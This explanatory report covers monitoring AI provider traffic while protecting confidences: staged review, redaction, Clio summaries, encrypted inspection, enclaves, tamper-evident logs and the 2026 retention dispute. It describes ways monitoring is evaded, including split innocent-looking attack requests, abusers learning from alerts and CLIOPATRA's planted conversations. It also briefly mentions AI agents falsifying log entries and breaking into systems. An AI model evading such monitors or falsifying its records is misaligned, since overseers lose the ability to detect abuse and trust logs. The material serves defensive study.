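Deleting conversations after a week limits what a thief can copy, but the company's employees can still read them during that week. Several techniques reduce how much people read, and a few let software check traffic without access to most of its content. These techniques protect against different readers, so a company has to decide whether it mainly wants to keep out its own staff, a supplier, the AI provider or a thief.

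### Inspection in stages

Staged inspection needs no new technology. Software first scans metadata for exchanges that seem unusual. A second program reads only those exchanges, and a person may open one only if that program raises an alert. To open it, the reviewer must give a reason and get two colleagues' approval, and the system records who opened what, when and why.

Microsoft uses software to check prompts and outputs for the OpenAI models it hosts, and authorised employees may open only what the software flags. They must use specially secured computers and get a team manager's approval. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too. Some customers can apply for modified monitoring, and those Microsoft approves are exempt from human review.

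A second approval would help most if it came from another department, because a reviewer and a manager on the same team may both want to close the same cases. If each approver lets through one in ten unjustified requests and their mistakes are independent, only one in 100 gets past both. Waiting for a second approval causes delay, which matters during an attack. A company could let one person approve urgent requests and have the second check them the next day.

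Starting with metadata has a bigger drawback, because it misses harmful exchanges. In the earlier example, a detector read a million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and raised about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose a metadata filter passes on only 5% of the innocent exchanges and 60% of the harmful ones. The same detector then reads about 50,000 exchanges and raises about 50 false alarms, but finds only six of the ten harmful exchanges. The filter would probably miss the pair of innocent-looking questions that OpenAI's Aleah Houze described. To catch attacks like that, software has to read every exchange, and the later stages have to keep people from reading them.

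Staged inspection hides conversations from most employees but not from the company, which can change its own rules. Customers with strict secrecy duties may want more protection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that members of a financial-industry group who worked with the company on safeguards for banks wanted to settle when, if ever, a person may look at conversations. OpenAI has previewed a system that removes the human review stage, so OpenAI staff would see only an alert's category and severity.

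### Removing names before storage

A company can also remove identifying details before it stores a trace or sends it to a supplier. It can delete them (redaction) or replace them with codes (pseudonymization), which still let a reader tell that two entries concern the same person. Either method can miss an identifier or destroy evidence an engineer needs.

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on the same traces. They built three artificial data-processing workflows and ran them 240 times, planting a fault in 210 runs. In one run, the request was for customer A's 64 records, but the output contained 16 records belonging to customer B.

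Xu and colleagues prepared 15 versions of each trace. A rule-based program read each version and proposed a repair, and another program applied the repair and ran the workflow again. A repair counted as a success only if the new output was correct. Separately, an attacking program with a list of 32 possible customers tried to work out whose records the request concerned.

| What the trace contained | Correct output after repair (of 210 faulty runs) | Attacker singled out the customer (of 240) | Customer's full identifier still recoverable (of 240) |
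|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Text with recognisable identifiers redacted | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Text with listed fields deleted | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms, new for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Making no repair at all would have given the correct output in 20 of the faulty runs, because some faults did no damage.

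Ordinary redaction did badly at both preserving evidence of faults and protecting confidences. In the example, it removed the two identifiers whose mismatch revealed the fault, but missed customer A's email address, which also appeared in encoded form in a notification. The full trace exposed other customers too, so the attacker often couldn't tell which of them the request concerned. Redaction removed many of the other names but left the right one, so the attacker singled out the customer more often after redaction than before.

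A comparison fact is a statement such as "none of these records belongs to the requested customer". Software with access to the full trace makes the comparison and passes on only the result. This depends on somebody foreseeing which comparisons an engineer will need, a difficulty banks also raised about application logs. When Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written repair program on 42 faults, it fixed all 42 with pseudonyms, 39 with comparison facts, and 28 with either kind of redaction. In two of the three failures with comparison facts, the trace lacked a file setting that the program needed.

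Numbers can also identify people. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the 15 methods Xu and colleagues used. Removing seven counters from the comparison-fact version stopped this attack, and the first program still made all its repairs. If a company reuses pseudonyms, an attacker can also link different traces about the same customer. Using new pseudonyms for each run made linking harder, but it remained easy in one of the three workflows.

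The zeros in the table are partly a product of the test, because the pseudonym software had a list of every form an identifier could take and the attacker searched for the same forms. Nobody has such a list for a medical letter, which may identify the witness even without her name. The comparison facts are more promising for the law firm. A trace could record that some of the extracts in the agent's third request came from other clients' cases, without naming a client or quoting any text. An engineer could tell from that record that the search tool needs fixing.

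### Summaries of many conversations

Sometimes a provider needs to know only what large numbers of customers are doing. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to omit private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
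3. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes groups that reveal private information.

Analysts using Clio see only summaries of conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the known categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A check of its results for 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

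Clio is much less useful against a lone attacker, because its minimum group size exists to hide anyone who stands out. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful and have little in common, Clio will probably discard them or bury them in larger groups. To act on a summary, a safety team also needs a way to trace it to the accounts involved. Anthropic had to know which accounts the spammers were using before it could ban them.

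In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations or coding sessions, none from business customers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a category. Results also depend heavily on how a question is worded. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one.

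Outsiders have tested whether the summaries protect privacy, with different results. Anthropic gave a group at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the material it planned to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the group identified nobody, although it linked one summary to a popular open-source project.

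In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed a more active attacker, who plants conversations to be grouped with the target's and influence the summary. They attacked their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public conversations and invented medical ones. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. Guessing from those facts alone succeeded for 22% of patients. The attack raised this to 39% when the copy used Claude models and 81% when it used Qwen models. In a harder test with 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker knew five symptoms but learned the disease of only 2% of patients, though every disease the attacker inferred was correct.

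Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, takes a random sample from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review the summaries. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

Sampling makes this attack a poor way to investigate a particular person. Suppose users have 100 million conversations during the study period (an invented figure) and the study samples 250,000, so each conversation has a one in 400 chance of selection. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations, the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation would still be missing 399 times out of 400. A safety team that summarised all its traffic would lose this protection, but an attacker would then need access to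 summaries that the company had no reason to publish.

Annamalai and colleagues think only a mathematical guarantee of privacy would be enough. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees but found them hard to apply to summaries in ordinary language.

### Searching encrypted text

In the techniques described so far, a program reads the plain text. Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015) showed in *BlindBox* that a network device can search for suspicious words in traffic it can't decrypt.

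The sender's computer encrypts a message with TLS as usual. It also cuts the text into short pieces and encrypts each one with a second key. An inspection device holds a list of suspicious words encrypted with that same key, so it can compare the two for matches. A cryptographic exchange at the start of the connection gives the device its encrypted list without revealing the key to the device or the list to the users. When a word matches, the device learns which word it was and where it occurred, but almost nothing about the rest of the message.

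An optional mode also lets the device decrypt the whole connection once it finds a single suspicious word, much as police can search once they have grounds for suspicion. To allow this, the sender attaches the TLS key to each encrypted piece in a form that only a match can unlock.

Matching single words was enough for parental filters and for finding marked documents leaving a company, but it could handle at most 5% of the rules in each of four collections used to detect intruders. Matching combinations of words raised this to between 29% and 67%, and the remaining rules required decryption.

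Once a connection was running, BlindBox scanned traffic about twice as fast as a common program that reads plain text. Setting up the connection was slow, taking 0.65 seconds with ten words and 97 seconds with about 3,000 rules. The typical web page also needed about 2.5 times as much data.

The method needs new software at both ends of the connection. At least one of the two parties has to be honest, since two conspirators can encrypt their messages before BlindBox inspects them. Users also have to trust whoever writes the list. If the law firm's opponent in the injury case could add the witness's name, the device would report every mention of her.

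### Proving that a message follows the rules

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues used such proofs in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022) to enforce a network's rules on encrypted traffic. Unlike BlindBox, their method works with existing TLS 1.3 servers.

When a computer joins the network, it downloads the rules. It then encrypts each message as usual and attaches a proof that it has the key and that the text inside follows the rules. The network device checks the proof and blocks the message if the proof is missing or wrong. It never receives the key or the text. The proof also has to tie the key to the connection's original handshake, because a dishonest user could otherwise invent a second key that decrypts the same message to harmless text.

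The device checked a proof in 2 to 5 milliseconds, but the user's computer needed about 14 seconds to produce one at the start of a connection and 3 to 8 seconds for each later message. It also had to store hundreds of megabytes of data. *Zombie*, by Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, later moved most of this work to times when the computer was idle, which cut the delay to under 0.3 seconds for a short message asking for a website's address. Searching a message for patterns, such as the format of a card number, still took 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte.

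At that speed, checking an agent's 400,000-byte request would take between seven and 13 minutes. The runtime resends most of the same text with its next request, so the delay would recur unless the software could reuse the earlier proof.

The cost comes from the form in which a computer has to state the rule. It must turn the whole check into equations, with no shortcuts for steps that turn out to be unnecessary. Even "is x equal to zero?" needs two equations and a helper number W:

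y × x = 0

W × x = 1 − y

If x is 0, the second equation forces y to be 1, meaning yes. If x is any other number, the first equation forces y to be 0, meaning no, and the computer satisfies the second by choosing W = 1/x. Checking against a list of forbidden addresses needs many such equations but is still manageable. Judging whether a conversation is preparation for a break-in takes a language model, which may perform billions of multiplications for each word. People can also disagree about what the conversation means, so there is no agreed rule to prove.

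These methods therefore suit simple rules about exact text. The law firm could use one to require proof that an agent's outgoing request contains none of the firm's passwords, without a proxy that decrypts the request. An agent could still disguise a password by encoding it. Grubbs and colleagues leave determined users some ways around the rules because they don't want to build a censorship tool. Neither method hides anything from the AI provider, which needs the plain text to run its model.

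### Letting a sealed program read

An enclave can handle judgements about meaning because the program inside it works on plain text. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts that memory and keeps other programs out, including the operating system. Before sending anything, a customer's software can check what is running there:

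1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program in the enclave. Any change to the program would change the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that belongs to the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program that experts have examined.
4. If they match, it encrypts the conversation so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

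A program in the enclave could look for attacks across several conversations and release only a label, such as "possible intrusion, high severity". This would hide the text from the provider's employees and from many thieves. In the largest theft that Dragos detected, the attackers apparently copied requests as they arrived. If the encrypted connection had ended inside an enclave, a thief elsewhere on the machine would have copied encrypted text. The model that answers the request would need the same protection, or the thief could copy the text there.

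Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the signing key, and the people who examined the program. An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it respects privacy. A label can also reveal a lot if the operator is free to change the question. Twenty yes-or-no answers about the same conversation can distinguish about a million (2^20) possibilities, which is enough to identify a diagnosis. Someone outside the company should therefore examine each new version of the program, although this would slow the response to a new kind of attack.

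*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, argues that such systems can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. It also lists unsolved problems, including software updates, incidents and appeals. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the provider can read the conversation. A security consultant whose account the program wrongly flagged might have to hand over a client's secrets to get the account reopened.

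Researchers have also broken the security of enclaves. They have worked out secrets from the time a processor takes or the power it uses, exploited the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and disturbed the voltage to cause revealing errors. Zhang and colleagues avoided enclaves for this reason, although they accept that the hardware could perform well. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates. Attacks by someone with physical access to the machine are harder to prevent, which is a serious weakness if the customer wants to keep out the provider that owns it. Enclaves therefore protect better against curious employees and remote intruders than against a provider determined to break its promise.

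### Records that reveal tampering

Staged inspection and enclaves both depend on accurate records of who opened a conversation or which program ran. An employee who has misused access has a reason to alter these records. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function to give each entry a short fingerprint, computed from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

The example below uses tiny numbers. A two-digit number stands for the content of each entry. The system encrypts it by adding a secret key and keeping the last two digits. To get the entry's fingerprint, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the encrypted content, and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. For the first entry, it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

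| Entry | Content | Key | Encrypted content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent fetches the email thread | 12 | 55 | 67 | 67 |
| 2. Agent sends the medical letter to the model | 47 | 81 | 28 | 93 |
| 3. Agent returns the summary | 30 | 9 | 39 | 84 |

For the second entry, 7 × 67 + 28 = 497, which leaves a remainder of 93. The firm gives the last fingerprint, 84, to someone outside the company. If an employee later changes the second entry's encrypted content from 28 to 29, its fingerprint becomes 94 and the last one becomes 91, so the outsider can tell something has changed.

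The outsider is essential because an employee who controls the whole log could otherwise recalculate every later fingerprint. With numbers this small, the employee could also adjust the third entry to get back to 84, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. It would have preserved the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified, which is another reason to have the gateway write the log instead of the agent.

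### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

If a witness asks for a letter to be deleted, the firm can destroy the key, 81, without changing the record. If it removed the second entry instead, the chain would no longer produce 84. Destroying the key leaves the encrypted content, 28, in place, so the fingerprints are still 67, 93 and 84. But nobody can recover the letter from the log, because every possible content fits some key. For example, 28 could come from the original content, 47, with a key of 81, or from 12 with a key of 16.

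This works only if each entry has its own key, since destroying a shared key would erase other entries too. The system must also calculate the fingerprints from the encrypted content. If it used the plain text, someone could calculate fingerprints for a few hundred possible diagnoses and see which one matched. The firm must destroy every copy of the key, including backups. Destroying the key doesn't erase the transcript on the lawyer's laptop or the passage at the translation company. A court can also forbid the firm to destroy the key, much as Judge Wang stopped OpenAI from deleting chats.

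### Splitting a key among three people

Until the firm destroys the key, anyone who holds it can read the entry on their own. The firm can prevent this by splitting the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it.

To split the key 81, the firm's software picks a random number, here 30. It multiplies 30 by each holder's number, adds 81, and takes the remainder after dividing by 101:

- Holder 1 gets 81 + 30 = 111, which leaves 10.
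- Holder 2 gets 81 + 60 = 141, which leaves 40.
- Holder 3 gets 81 + 90 = 171, which leaves 70.

The software then deletes the key and the random number. The shares lie on a straight line, and the key is the line's value at holder number 0. Holders 1 and 2 can work it out together. Their shares differ by 30, so they subtract 30 from holder 1's share of 10 to get −20, then add 101 to get 81. Holder 1 alone has only the number 10, which fits any key. For example, if the key were 50 and the random number 61, holder 1's share would also be 10.

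A split key enforces the two-approval rule in a way an administrator can't switch off. Two holders can still conspire, and once they rebuild the key, either could keep a copy. It is safer to have them send their shares to a hardware module that decrypts one entry, records the request and deletes the key. The split protects only the stored entry, not the copy that went to the provider.

Splitting a key also changes how the firm erases an entry. If one holder loses a share, the other two can still read the entry. To make it unreadable, at least two of the three holders have to destroy their shares, and the witness would need some way to know that they had.

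## Who should hold the logs?

Splitting a key determines who can open an entry, but someone still has to store the encrypted text, run the software that searches it, and receive and act on the alerts. A provider that logs its customers' traffic usually does all of this itself. In 2026 AI providers and their business customers argued about dividing these jobs, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic had started moving the stored text to their customers.

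### The retention dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It would keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days to catch attacks spread over several exchanges, and longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. The change affected organisations that had zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic noted that nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations it already kept.

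The terms of access were stricter than those of an ordinary company log. According to The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026), Anthropic's employees could open a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read the conversations in software that blocked copying and downloading. The system recorded each access in a log the reviewers couldn't alter.

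Many customers still refused. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. This overstates the law, since the GDPR has no fixed ban on 30-day storage, but a law firm had good reason to hesitate. Customers also told Anthropic that when they add another company that stores sensitive data, they have to notify all their own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits.

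OpenAI offered such customers an alternative on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing and promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could have ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

Commercial pressure probably helped. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. The Stack reported that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, so CX Today's headline overstates the change when it says Anthropic dropped its retention requirement. The argument was now about who should keep the log rather than whether one should exist.

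### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI began introducing its system in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's review of the terms, describes OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. An approved customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. Its deletion rules must leave the records in place for 30 days.
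2. The customer's agent sends a request, and the model answers. OpenAI's safety software checks the exchange.
3. If that software refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated software examines related exchanges together.
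6. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
7. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records, and may share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

Storing only selected exchanges protects confidences but can break up the evidence. Suppose the third step stores 30% of the exchanges in an attack, each independently of the others. For the pair of innocent-looking questions in Aleah Houze's example, the chance that the system stores both is 0.3², or 9%. For an attack spread over ten exchanges, the chance that it stores at least two is:

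1 − 0.7^10 − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 85%

The 30% figure is invented, but the comparison suggests that the system is much better suited to long attacks than short ones. Anthropic's June rule kept every exchange, so an investigator would have had both questions.

A provider may still be able to read data protected by a "customer-managed key". In OpenAI's general guide to such keys, the master key stays in the customer's own cloud account, but the customer gives OpenAI a role that can use it to encrypt and decrypt. OpenAI's software can therefore read the data until the customer withdraws that permission. If the key service logs requests, the customer can also see when OpenAI used the key. For Private Safety Processing, Convective reports that OpenAI's own key can't decrypt a record by itself if the customer has switched on customer-managed keys. A customer that hasn't switched them on should ask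 what OpenAI's key can decrypt by itself.

OpenAI's data terms, as they stood in late November, also reserve two alternatives. OpenAI may tell a particular customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. Nobody reviews it unless the law requires a review.
- Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI may impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its software flags, and employees may read it.

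The legal exception in Private Retention may matter mainly for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. US law requires OpenAI to report these images, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review even under ZDR. But the exception is worded more broadly, so a customer can't assume that a court order would produce only unreadable text.

### How Anthropic's system differs

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has three controls, which a customer can choose separately. The first puts the monitoring data in the customer's own Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage. The second encrypts it with the customer's keys. The third makes the review fully automatic, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. If a customer chooses only the first, Anthropic's reviewers may still open flagged conversations.

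Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic, in which new exchanges replace the oldest. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that somebody has stolen a customer's credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. One bank said it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection."

This makes sense for a bank whose employee has lost a password, because the bank wants to know and can respond quickly. It also suits customers with strict rules about who may read what. Many of them told Anthropic that human review was useful but had to be done by their own trained and cleared staff.

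It also creates work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Suppose the law firm's agents handle 60,000 exchanges a month and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent exchanges, as in the earlier example. The firm would get about 60 false alarms a month. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, it would get less than one real alert a month on average. Whoever reads the queue may soon start closing alerts without checking them properly. That person could also see cases that the firm has walled off from most of its staff.

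The table compares the fullest version of each system.

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Exchanges that software refers or a sampling rule selects | Activity data for monitoring; Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how much |
| Where | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft account | Customer's Amazon, Microsoft or Google account |
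| Keys | Customer-managed keys available | Customer-managed keys available |
| Who runs the detector | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |
| Who reads the flagged text | Customer | Customer |
| State in late November | In phased release since 22 September | Phased release planned for the autumn, with access by application |

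Anthropic had aimed for broad availability in the autumn, but in late November its help page still described a phased introduction and offered eligible customers temporary ZDR, which by then also covered Fable 5.2. Anthropic may change or withdraw that arrangement. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* invites organisations to apply but doesn't guarantee access.

### What the companies have not explained

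Neither company's announcement gives the detector's error rate or the number of attacks it has found. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its data terms now refer customers to one of the paper's appendices. The terms themselves don't give the sampling rate.

It is also unclear where Anthropic's software decrypts the text. Anthropic warns that customers who use their own storage will pay their cloud company for "reads, writes, and data egress". Egress fees are usually charges for moving data out of a cloud company's network, so some of the text may travel to a detector elsewhere. That could be secure, but some of the log would then leave the bank.

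Both systems also leave unspecified how the detector connects exchanges from different customers. If a thief uses one stolen account at a bank and another at a hospital, each store may contain only one innocent-looking question. OpenAI could perhaps compare the entries in its index, and Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts". But a bank may not want its records searched together with a hospital's.

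Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, summed up the original disagreement in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was feasible but hard to verify. A customer can inspect its own storage, but it can't tell from outside whether the provider has kept another copy. Neither system would stop a thief who copies requests as they arrive.

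### Who is left out

ZDR doesn't cover people who use OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios, and never has, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic also still keeps conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans. So a person who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis gets less protection than a bank's marketing department. Part of the difference is that consumers are harder to vet and usually can't manage encrypted cloud storage. But their secrets are no less important, and a provider could give them automated review without making them run any storage.

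Small firms may also struggle to meet the providers' conditions. OpenAI requires approval and customer-controlled storage, and Anthropic checks eligibility. Anthropic's temporary ZDR covers only a customer's own internal applications. If the law firm buys its agent from a software company, that company needs separate terms with Anthropic before it can pass the protection on. The temporary offer doesn't cover the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use.

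The gaps in OpenAI's ZDR cause more trouble for agents, because several services that store conversations, files or the state of an agent's task aren't eligible. A developer can therefore lose the protection by choosing a convenient feature. Neither company's system gives the witness any say, since the storage and keys belong to the customer.

### Five possible holders

Besides the provider and the deployer, users could keep their own logs. An independent custodian could also keep logs for many companies, as an escrow agent holds money for a buyer and seller, or a public authority could keep them.

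| Holder | Finding patterns across customers | Resisting tampering | Exposure to theft and court orders | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Strong within its own service | Strong against customers, weak against itself | One theft or order can reach many customers | Its own model may have caused the harm |
| Deployer | Weak | Weak if it has something to hide | Each store is small, but security varies | It may be the abuser or the source of a leak |
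| User | Very weak | Weak, especially if the agent can edit the log | Smallest store, often on an ordinary laptop | The user may be the abuser |
| Independent custodian | Strong if several providers take part | Strong if neither side controls it | A large target if it holds readable text | Depends on who pays it |
| Public authority | Potentially the strongest | Strong against companies | Potentially the largest target | It may want the logs for other investigations |

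The provider has the best claim to run the detector, because it already receives every request and can compare customers. It has a weaker claim to keep the evidence. METR, for instance, had to rely on OpenAI for records of a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. A provider may also be reluctant to close the account of a customer that pays it millions.

Deployers already hold many of the same confidences. The law firm has the medical letter in its case files, so a log in the firm's own storage exposes the witness to fewer new organisations than a log at the provider. But spreading logs among deployers doesn't necessarily reduce theft. Suppose a provider serves 1,000 deployers, each with 50 sessions a day, and somebody keeps everything for 30 days. The provider has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, and each deployer, with fewer security staff, has a 5% chance:

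| Who stores the sessions | Sessions lost in one break-in | Average sessions lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | 1,500,000 | 15,000 |
| 1,000 deployers | 1,500 | 75,000 |

With these invented figures, moving the logs prevents a single enormous theft but makes the average loss five times as large. If the deployers were as secure as the provider, moving the logs would not change the average. Encrypting the logs under well-guarded keys would help in both cases, and a large bank may well guard its keys better than an AI company does.

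The risk of court orders is a clearer reason for the deployer to hold the logs. An order to an AI provider, like the one in *The New York Times* case, can cover a huge number of people's chats, whereas an order to the law firm would reach only the firm's records. The firm would also know which records are privileged and have a professional duty to object to disclosing them. But if the firm keeps logs, an opponent in litigation could demand them.

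A user's own log is too easy to lose or change to be the main security record, but it could protect an employee. If the firm blamed a lawyer for an email that the agent had sent on its own initiative, the lawyer would want a copy of the log that the firm couldn't edit.

A public authority that held every provider's logs could in principle find an attack that moves from one provider to another. But a government with access to ordinary people's conversations would be tempted to search them for unrelated offences, and in Europe a duty to supply them would conflict with the rulings against mass retention. The government might also deploy agents itself. It is better to let the authority seek particular records through a court than to have it hold everyone's.

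An independent custodian could provide most of the benefit without holding a copy of every company's traffic. A full copy would make it another target of the kind that *Keys Under Doormats* warned about. Instead, it could, for example, store fingerprints of the records, which would reveal a later change or deletion, and hold one share of the key that decrypts them. If providers paid the custodian, they might choose one that would defer to them, so customers should have a say in appointing it.

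### When the deployer is the abuser

Customer-held logs work well when the deployer and the provider want to catch the same person, such as a thief or a dishonest employee, but they work badly when the deployer is the wrongdoer. For example, a company that sells security tests might also use its agents to break into businesses that never hired it.

Under Anthropic's June rule, a reviewer could open the flagged conversations, see which businesses were in danger and warn them. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn that the account had triggered, say, a severe cyber alert. It could close the account, but it couldn't read the victims' names unless the abuser chose to share them. The abuser would receive the full alert and could use it to work out how to avoid triggering another.

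The abuser also controls the evidence, so it could delete the records or withdraw the key, despite having agreed to keep both available. OpenAI's index should make a missing record noticeable, but it can't recover the text. OpenAI could move the company to Safety Retention and read what it flags from then on. But OpenAI has promised to give notice first, so a guilty customer would probably leave or behave well for a while.

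A bigger concern is that Anthropic's announcement describes alerts to the customer but doesn't mention any signal to Anthropic. If no such signal exists, an abusive customer would be the only one alerted to its own misconduct. Anthropic checks requests as they arrive, and its usage rules and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement. Those checks could stop an obviously malicious request, but they are much less useful against an attack split into requests that each look innocent.

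Vetting customers reduces the risk, since a major bank, for example, is unlikely to be a front for hackers. But respectable companies can still do harm, and relying on vetting tends to exclude small and new businesses. A better safeguard would be to copy the encrypted records to an independent custodian as soon as the detector raises a severe alert, before notifying the deployer. The provider, deployer and custodian would each hold one of three key shares, and any two shares could open a record.

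If the deployer refused to cooperate, the provider and custodian could open the record. If the provider's own model had misbehaved, the deployer and custodian could open it without the provider. Most of the severe alerts might be false, but as long as the custodian refused to help open records without good evidence, a false alert would only leave it holding some unreadable text for a while.

Under this arrangement, the custodian would have to respond quickly during an attack, and a key share that is quickly available is harder to guard. The provider and deployer could also open records together without the custodian, although both already had access to the plain text when the agent sent it. Still, the arrangement is a much narrower form of escrow than governments wanted in the 1990s, because it covers only records that already exist and have triggered a severe alert.

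### How could a victim get the evidence?

Suppose the dishonest testing company breaks into a clinic. The clinic discovers the intrusion 20 days later and suspects an AI agent. If logs are kept for 30 days, the clinic has 10 days to identify the agent's provider and deployer and persuade someone to preserve the evidence, and a lawsuit will usually take longer than that.

Neither announcement describes a way for an outside victim to request a search. OpenAI lets customers share information to support an investigation into verified abuse, but the customer, who is the suspect here, decides whether to share it. Anthropic's default policy lets it keep data longer for a safety investigation, so a quick complaint could preserve the evidence if Anthropic holds it. Anthropic's description of customer-held storage doesn't explain what would happen to the same complaint if the customer held the data.

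Providers could separate preserving a record from reading it. The clinic would submit evidence from its own systems, such as the time of the attack and a piece of the attacker's code. Software would find and preserve matching records without telling the clinic what they contained. A judge could then decide whether to release the relevant part. If secrecy was no longer necessary, the judge would hear from the deployer first.

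The search terms would need limits. If the law firm's opponent could search for the witness's name, it could learn which firms were discussing her. Restricting searches to traces from the victim's own systems would prevent most such misuse. An independent custodian could check the request and forward it to several providers, since a victim may not know which company's model the attacker used.

If the witness's diagnosis leaks, she has no attacker's code to submit, but she may know a distinctive phrase from the letter. Once she has proved her identity, a custodian could check which companies' records contain that phrase and tell her the dates and recipients. She wouldn't need to see the law firm's prompts or learn anything about its client. The check would work only if somebody still had the text or a searchable fingerprint of it.

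### What outside assessors may see

An assessor working inside a provider could check things that customers can't, including whether the company really keeps no second copy. Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders in during late 2026, but mainly to study how their models behave.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The staff's access doesn't necessarily include customers' conversations, because most Anthropic employees couldn't open those under the June terms.

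OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four assessors. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The terms below come from the assessors' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's announcement.

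| Assessor | What it studies | Records it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings |
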